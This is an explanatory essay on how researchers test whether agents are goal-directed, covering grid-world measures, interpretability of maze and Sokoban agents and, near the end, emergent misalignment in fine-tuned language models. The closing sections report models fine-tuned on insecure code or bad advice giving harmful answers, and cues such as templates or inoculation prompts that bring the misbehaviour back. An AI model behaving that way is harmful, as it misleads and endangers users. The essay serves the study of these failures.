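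One example is a program that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all the labels are right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the rewards favour the second, unintended goal, because only a program that reproduces the mistakes gets the highest reward.

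The theorem about ambiguous environments applies to training methods that do not favour any one of the agents that do equally well, and it does not give the probability of the bad outcome. An inductive bias towards the intended goal would make that outcome less likely, but we could not confirm this bias from the training rewards.

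## How can one test whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for a policy that wanders aimlessly, and the limits Bellot and colleagues proved assume the agent has a goal. Neither helps a researcher decide whether "it goes to the lamp" describes an agent better than "it steps right until the square is bright". Several formal tests do. Some compare how well a goal and rival explanations predict the behaviour, and another checks how the system would respond if its actions had different effects.

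### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain an object either by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it tries to maximise. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

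Their test takes a recorded path and asks how probable it was under each kind of description. On their grid, a triangle moves up, down, left or right among four coloured balloons. Each goal-seeking model heads for one balloon and makes mistakes at some rate, with all rates equally likely in advance. Each device model reacts only to its last move and to the kind of square in front of it. Averaging over all the models of each kind gives two likelihoods, L_agent and L_device. If both kinds of description were equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

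P(agent | path) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device)

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps right through empty squares, towards the red balloon and away from the other three. The red-balloon model learns only how reliable the triangle is, so it assigns the observed steps probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/11. It is one of four goal models, so L_agent is about 1/44. The device models must learn which of four moves the triangle makes in this situation, so they assign probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, which multiply to 1/286. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 0.87.

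A triangle that always steps right would take the same path, so a reflex can pass this test if it happens to lead to a candidate goal. Starting the triangle where stepping right leads away from every balloon would quickly reverse the result. The result also depends on the list of goals. With 400 equally likely goals, only one of which fitted the path, the probability would fall from 0.87 to 0.06.

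Orseau and colleagues chose the paths for their own trials by hand. Their test classed running in circles and turning at every wall as device behaviour, and a direct route to a balloon as agent behaviour. It also classed a 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away as agent behaviour, because the simple reactions on the device list predicted that route even less well than the agent explanation did.

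One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The devices predicted it much better than models with a single fixed goal, but models that could occasionally switch goals predicted it far better than either. Whether the path counts as a device's or an agent's therefore depends on whether the analyst allows goals to change. In the switching models, a switch can happen at any moment, with decreasing probability, and is not linked to features of the situation. These models could fit an agent whose goals depend on context, but they would not show what triggers each goal.

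A large table of responses can also pass the test. A table that lists the best move towards one balloon from every square produces the same paths as a planner, and the experiment's list of devices contains no such table. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version in which a device can be any computer program and shorter programs get more weight. A table of one move for each of 400 squares takes 800 bits, while naming one of those squares as a goal takes about 9, so the goal is usually the better explanation. They make the same point about the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It can play well without searching ahead, and describing it as trying to win is far shorter than listing its weights.

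The general version has its own difficulty, because a program that plans towards a goal also counts as a device. The device explanation can therefore be longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, which reduces this problem.

### The check by Langosco and colleagues

Langosco and colleagues built this test into their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward after the shift and the agent models predict its paths better, on average, than the device models. They checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and each extra unit means the model rated the path about 2.7 times less likely.

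| Behaviour | Goal-seekers | Devices | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves incompetently from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy, the difference of 15.9 corresponds to odds of about eight million to one in favour of an agent. For the incapable policy, the difference is about 3 in favour of the devices, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 against an agent, or a probability of 0.05 for an agent. The published probability is 0.0674, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded likelihoods.

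The test can only classify behaviour as coming from an agent or a device, even when neither description predicts it better than chance, so the 0.0674 does not mean that the researchers found a rule behind the incompetent behaviour. Guessing each of 50 moves at random from four options gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The devices did no better than that, and the goal-seekers did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues' test similarly assigned 100 random moves to a device with probability 0.92, although neither kind of model beat guessing.

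Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths in this check themselves rather than taking them from trained networks. The misgeneralising path was the shortest route to the old goal position. The incapable path moved at random for up to 50 steps, but followed the old route if it crossed it. The candidate goals included every accessible square, so the right answer was on the list. The check shows that the formula separates clear cases, but not that it would correctly classify the CoinRun agent, whose apparent goal of moving right is not a place in the level. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful lists of goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their description of the CoinRun agent as goal-directed is therefore based on their judgement of its behaviour, not on this calculation.

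The verdict applies only to the conditions in which the researchers recorded the paths, so it may change after a shift.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score that is zero when a goal predicts no better than guessing. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The analyst names a goal and uses the Boltzmann-rational model to predict the system's choices at every value of β. MEG is the advantage over guessing at the value that fits best:

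MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(choice) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β(choice) is the predicted probability of the choice the system made, n is the number of options, and the sum is over all decisions in a run.

In one example, a mouse smells whether a piece of cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

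Fitting β means the score does not depend on the units the analyst uses to measure the goal. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. They note that a minus sign could distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

Now suppose that another mouse ignores the smell and always goes right. Its score for cheese depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese:

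| Mouse | Cheese always on the right | On the right 80% of the time | On the right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |

A reflex can therefore get the maximum score for cheese in training and zero after a shift. In the middle column, it gets the same score as a mouse that follows the cheese but makes mistakes. The last column distinguishes the two because it breaks the connection between "right" and "cheese", as the tests with misplaced coins did in CoinRun.

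If the goal is unknown, the analyst searches a class of goals and reports the highest score. For the mouse that always goes right, a search limited to goals about cheese would give 0 in the last column, but one that included the mouse's position would give 0.69, for the goal of being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the candidate goals can refer to its own actions, so the analyst has to leave the actions out. Even then, a reflex or a large lookup table scores high if it reliably brings about an outcome that a candidate goal describes. A system may also score low because its goal was not among the candidates, so a low score does not show that it has no goal.

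MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero for the rewarded goal and for any goal the search could find. They then enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and tested optimal policies for each size. The score for the rewarded goal fell, because reaching a larger region is easier and so is weaker evidence of directed behaviour. The score for the best goal the search found stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward function described them better.

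MEG can't always separate an end from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate condition, its score for that condition is at least as high as its score for the outcome. So an agent that works towards a result next week will also appear directed at whatever must be true tomorrow for that result to happen. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

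### Would the system have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test based only on what a system does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to fit a pipe and stopped the water very effectively. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would have adapted its policy if its actions had affected the world differently. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

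"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese and knows about the change should now choose left.

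A further experiment distinguishes a goal from a means to it. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system if the system's agents respond optimally to every change and a few other conditions hold.

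The mouse has to know about the change, which makes the test difficult to apply to networks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn about it over repeated trials. A network with frozen weights usually can't, so they conclude that a trained policy is in general not an agent by their definition, although the policy together with its training process is. Retraining the network on the new ice would teach it, through reward, to choose left. They say the same of a thermostat. It would keep sending the same signals if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

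Retraining a network with a different reward tests whether the training process responds to reward, not how the finished network will behave. If researchers moved the reward in CoinRun from the coin to a monster and trained the network again, the new policy would probably seek monsters, but the original policy would still run past misplaced coins. Even a reflex such as "always step right" passes a test that allows retraining, because training on a mirrored level would have produced "always step left".

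Actor-critic training is another example. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as an agent whose goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic as an agent whose goal is to predict reward accurately. This reasonably describes how the two adapt during training, but it would not have let anyone predict that the frozen CoinRun actor would run through the permeable wall.

A network with frozen weights could pass the test if it had memory, because it might switch direction within the same run after slipping a few times. A large enough table with an entry for every history of slips would also switch, so researchers would need to choose changes that were absent from training, as in a devaluation test.

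This criterion requires the analyst to list the variables, though not the possible reward functions. If the analyst leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The analyst must also label some variables as mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his later co-authors object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without these labels, and that the method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings.

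### Measures from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to distinguish agents that lack a goal from agents that lack the ability to achieve it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues. The method measures what an agent can do in controlled settings, works out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compares this with what it does. In the corridor, an agent that can't step left would not be rated less goal-directed for failing to reach food on square 1. The method suits systems that follow instructions better than it suits the CoinRun agent, because nobody can tell that agent to fetch a misplaced coin.

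*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with capability tests. It then changes the layout of a grid without making the task easier or harder, and checks whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. Other tests include several goals at once. Keeping a route the same length may not keep the task equally difficult. If a corridor is mirrored, the food is just as far away, but an agent that has only ever stepped right may find it much harder to reach.

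Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry, and argue that no general method distinguishes a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. If the maze contains no cheese, all behaviour is equally good for getting cheese, so a measure can't distinguish searching from wandering. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on the other's, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues already treat a MEG score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so this conclusion weakens MEG less than it seems to. A researcher can still learn that the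 goal of reaching cheese predicts a mouse's choices in many mazes and the goal of going right does not.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims more broadly that whether a system such as a thermostat has agency depends on a chosen reference frame. Under the causal criterion, for example, the thermostat fails on its own but passes when it is considered together with its designers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on that criterion but replaces its yes-or-no answer with degrees of agency. It classes the thermostat as purely reactive, with no model of outcomes, and ranks systems partly by how they adapt. Its distinction between contextual and parametric adaptation roughly matches the difference between a network that responds to a change within a run and one that needs new weights.

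*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against inferring agency from outward behaviour at all, because mimicry can be mistaken for agency, and instead proposes a condition on how a system processes information. The objection applies fully to the agents-and-devices test and to MEG, because each gives the same result for a planner and a lookup table that produce the same moves, however many mazes the researchers try.

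## What does looking inside the network add?

A planner and a lookup table can make the same moves but produce them in different ways. Anyone with access to a network can record its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input, and can overwrite some of them to see whether the agent acts differently.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

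### One mouse, two destinations

When the cheese was outside the training region, the same frozen network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues looked for maze features that predicted where it would go. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square.

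A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese 82.4% of the time in mazes it had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. As each distance grew, the mouse became less likely to go to the cheese. The researchers conclude that the network has context-dependent goals, since a random choice between cheese and corner would not depend on the layout of the maze.

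An agent with one fixed way of weighing the cheese against the corner could produce much of this pattern, because it would favour nearby cheese if it valued both places but discounted distant rewards. The effect of straight-line distances fits that explanation poorly, since the mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient agent should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese close by activates cheese-seeking, but the evidence for this detail is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, and in four of them the estimated effect of this distance was zero or reversed.

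The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. The agent may respond less strongly to cheese that is far from where it found cheese in training.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid, called a channel, is laid out roughly like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose pattern followed the cheese when they moved it.

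If these channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both. If it is in a different place, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved there. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

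A broader measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, gave weaker results. The average was 1.26% with cheese in a random position and 0.88% with cheese in the same position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Most squares in a maze offer little choice, which keeps all these averages low, but the gap between 1.26% and 0.88% is still smaller than we would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

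The researchers then edited the network by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value. The agent often ignored the cheese and headed for the matching part of the maze. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, calculated the probability of each step on the direct route to the targeted position, and took the geometric mean. In 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

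These scores are per-step probabilities of staying on the route, not rates of reaching the target. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of following the whole route without deviating, and 0.695 gives 2.6%, although an agent that deviates may still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, because several channels do similar work, and as retargetable, because edits can redirect the agent. Both descriptions fit the results, but real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares further from the route to the corner, much as the agent often ignored distant cheese. Both edited positions and real cheese therefore seem to attract the agent only in some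 contexts.

It is less clear that the channels represent a goal rather than the location of an object, since an agent that avoided cheese would also need to know where it was. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations as it ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have increased the attraction, unless that was already at its limit. Subtraction usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The vector therefore seems to represent that cheese is at a certain place.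 The agent's attraction to that place must depend on how later layers use this information.

The agent's attraction to the corner is even less well understood. The researchers made a similar vector from two versions of a maze, one with a path that reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. They did not identify a set of channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese.

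### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. Mistakes are often permanent because it can't pull the boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there. A mouse in a maze can walk back after a wrong turn. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on several studies of Sokoban agents, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP that this difference makes training favour long-term planning more strongly in Sokoban than in a maze. He still expected most trained networks to contain several mechanisms, such as a tendency to go right, alongside any main goal.

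In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban agent whose designers had given it no planning procedure. Its network keeps an internal state with the same layout as the board and updates it several times before each move. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. These predictions can be checked only after the agent has finished the level.

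A probe can succeed by working out the answer itself from the board, so Bush and colleagues trained other probes for comparison on the agent's input, a symbolic description of the board. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better, which means the network had already computed something about its future moves. The pushes that the activation probes predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

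To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels, depending on the layer edited. With random edits of similar size, it did so in at most 34%.

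### Decoding a feature is not finding a goal

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on another agent of the same design, using difficult standard levels. They measured how well a probe could predict each feature and, separately, how often editing that feature changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

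| Feature the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next target seems most like a goal, but editing it almost never had the intended effect. Probes could predict the next box about as well as the agent's direction, and editing either one had little effect. A network can contain information without using it in the form that a probe detects.

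A representation can also affect an agent's actions without being a goal. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found channels in the same network that collect the next move just before the agent makes it. Editing those channels changed the action in 99.7% of cases, more often than editing any other group. But a representation of "step left now" is not a goal, because it stops being useful once the agent has taken the step.

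A feature works as a goal only if changing it redirects the agent in many different situations and the agent finds new means in each. Suppose a researcher edits an activation that seems to hold the lamp's position in the corridor. If the agent then steps left when it is to the right of the edited position and right when it is to the left, the activation works like a target. If it steps left wherever it starts, the edit only makes it go left. The edited cheese channels partly pass this test, because the agent found its way to the edited position through mazes with different walls. The Sokoban edits change the agent's route but not its goal of getting every box onto a target.

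In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. This is better evidence of a stable goal than the successful edits, because the agent returned to solving the level after the researchers changed its plan.

A failed edit is hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the effects of such edits depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the kind of input. In the 2025 Sokoban study, for example, editing individual channels instead of relying on probes raised the success rate for the agent's direction from 20.7% to 53.2%, using a more lenient measure than the one in the table. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's movements. Poor results for the next target might also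 be due to a poor probe.

### Reading odd behaviour from the inside

Activations can also help explain behaviour that can look pointless or incompetent from the outside. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The 2024 study found that the agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, by 0.96 points of prediction score per step against 0.60. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time for computation.

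The agent trained on 10 by 10 boards and, with an adapted output, could solve simple zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 but none larger. According to the 2025 study, the planned route fades as it gets longer because the network's weights are only strong enough for the distances in training. Multiplying the weights that maintain the route by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence that the agent failed because of limited capability rather than a different goal, since strengthening the existing mechanism restored success at the intended task without new training.

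The same study found a small difference between the agent's apparent goal and how the network selects a route. The agent normally takes the shortest route, which the penalty for each step encourages, but the researchers found no measure of length in the channels that hold the plan. The network extends several routes at once, and the first to connect a box to a target, usually a shorter one, suppresses the others.

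If this account is right, the network should choose a longer route when that route is given a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. So although "take the shortest route" predicts the agent's usual behaviour, the network doesn't contain that rule.

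The researchers go further and say that the agent pursues a learned goal by internal reasoning. Whether this is true depends partly on whether a goal requires internal search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares plans by their predicted value, though with low confidence. Even the more detailed 2025 account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle's shape can change its plan.

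### Trying to give an agent a new goal

Bush later tried to find and change goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The game rewards many achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters, so an agent might keep track of which one it is pursuing. *Searching for Goals* reports that probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted its likely current aims. But probes given only the game's observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions often make the next task obvious. Using the probes to edit the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

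A second method changed the agent's weights. Bush trained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy on the new task.

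This shows that a small change can redirect the agent, but it is weak evidence that the original network stored a goal in those weights. The transplanted values came from training on the new reward, so they may have added a tendency or strengthened an existing one. Bush suspects that they strengthened immediate responses, such as approaching a cow when one is in view, rather than changing the aim of a long-term plan. He also found no common set of weights that he could change to give the agent any goal he chose. The probes' failure is also limited evidence, because they can detect only information that the network stores in a simple, linear form.

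### Predicting a shift in advance

Looking inside the network could be most useful before a distribution shift, when the agent's behaviour in the new conditions is still unknown. None of these studies of maze, Sokoban and Craftax agents used the network's internals to predict behaviour before a shift. Mini and colleagues fitted their three distances to the mouse's behaviour after the cheese had moved, and Taufeeque and colleagues explained the failures on large levels after seeing them. The experiment with the longer route came closest, because the researchers derived their prediction from the mechanism, but they tested it by writing partial plans into the network rather than by changing the agent's environment.

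Predicting an agent's behaviour would require knowing its beliefs as well as its plans, and some newer work looks for both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to reconstruct an agent's internal map of a grid, its estimated distance to the goal and its planned moves, then checks whether its behaviour makes sense given that information. If an agent walks to the wrong square, the map could help show whether it was seeking something else or was wrong about where the goal was. The timing of the measurement matters because the activations contain more about the overall layout and later moves before the model reasons in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

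Langosco and colleagues' method of training maze agents would suit a direct test. They trained 15 networks, placing the cheese in regions that ranged from a single square to 15 by 15, and the two networks with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. Researchers could train new networks in the same way and show each one images with the cheese in unfamiliar places. From the responses of the cheese channels, without looking at the action probabilities, they would predict which networks will go to the cheese and how far from the corner. They would record these predictions before letting the agents move, then check whether they were more accurate than predictions based only on the size of the training region.

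## Can the goals of language models be read from their behaviour?

Researchers can learn a lot about a maze agent by moving the cheese and watching where the agent goes. Language models are harder to study this way, partly because their training has several stages. Developers first train the network to predict a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and often then by reward. Each stage can leave tendencies in the model, as the first goal object did in Brown and Young's mazes, and outsiders rarely know everything the training data contained.

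A language model also receives instructions in its prompt, so an observer has to distinguish goals the user supplied from goals learned in training. Unlike the mouse in the corner maze, many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text known as a chain of thought. But stating a reason is also behaviour, and the stated reason may not be what caused the action.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

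In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

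*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in ordinary conversation and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. It also describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the answers were just as insecure, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control model became broadly misaligned. Betley's team suggested that the request matters because it lets the insecure answer make sense without malicious intent.

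Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, after training on incorrect advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

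Wang and colleagues got a similar result from training by reward, in which a grader gave high scores to inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the network.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested this and other remedies with both the standard questions and versions that resembled the harmful training data.

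They first made a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. It did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

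They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue in this case was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The table compares mixing in ordinary conversations with two other remedies.

| Remedy and model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% conversations, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
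| The same mixture, GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Have users request insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The remedies differ greatly in how much misalignment they leave. The rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, all from two of the eight questions, so it is weak evidence that later training on good examples merely hides the problem. The evidence is much stronger for mixtures. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the template.

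Underspecification helps to explain this. If every training example involves code, the data fit both "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers when the task looks like code". Adding ordinary conversations rules out only the first, and training then seems to produce something close to the second. Similarly, a corridor agent might learn to go to the lamp only when the lamp is on its right.

Developers also use a remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to each fine-tuning example that makes the bad behaviour expected, then leave the instruction out after training. As with overshadowing in animals, the model should then be less likely to learn to give bad answers when the instruction is absent. But the instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant".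 The model later gave misaligned answers even when given harmless instructions, such as one to be a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 and a version fine-tuned on secure code did not.

Some of the cues would be very hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies when users asked its name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and excluded one in which inoculation failed. The other nine rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did so with the one from training. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some of these models were unaffected and others called themselves Hitler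 in 90% of replies, although the models differed only in their random seeds. Some replies gave the name even when the instruction was never to adopt unexpected characters.

The training method also matters. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. For another model, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate further. These were small fine-tuning experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from the AI company Anthropic. After safety training, a model behaved well in conversations, but up to 70% of its earlier misalignment remained in some tests that required it to carry out tasks.

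### A goal, a persona or a triggered response

The model's behaviour does not fit a goal of harming people, though someone who saw only its answers about Nazis and bank robbery might infer one. Such a goal would explain the breadth of the behaviour, but advising a user to rob a bank is a poor way to cause harm, because most people would recognise the advice as bad and stop trusting the model. The standard tests also consist of single questions, so a model cannot use them to pursue an outcome over several steps or try another route when one fails.

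Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas, the kinds of character that a model learns to imitate from its training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected ten features, out of about 2.1 million, that made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened. The most effective one is active on text that they interpret as the speech of toxic characters.

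These features were selected for their ability to cause misalignment, so the fact that they cause it is not independent evidence. Weakening them reduced misalignment in several fine-tuned models, which is more informative. The chains of thought of reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also sometimes included references to another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

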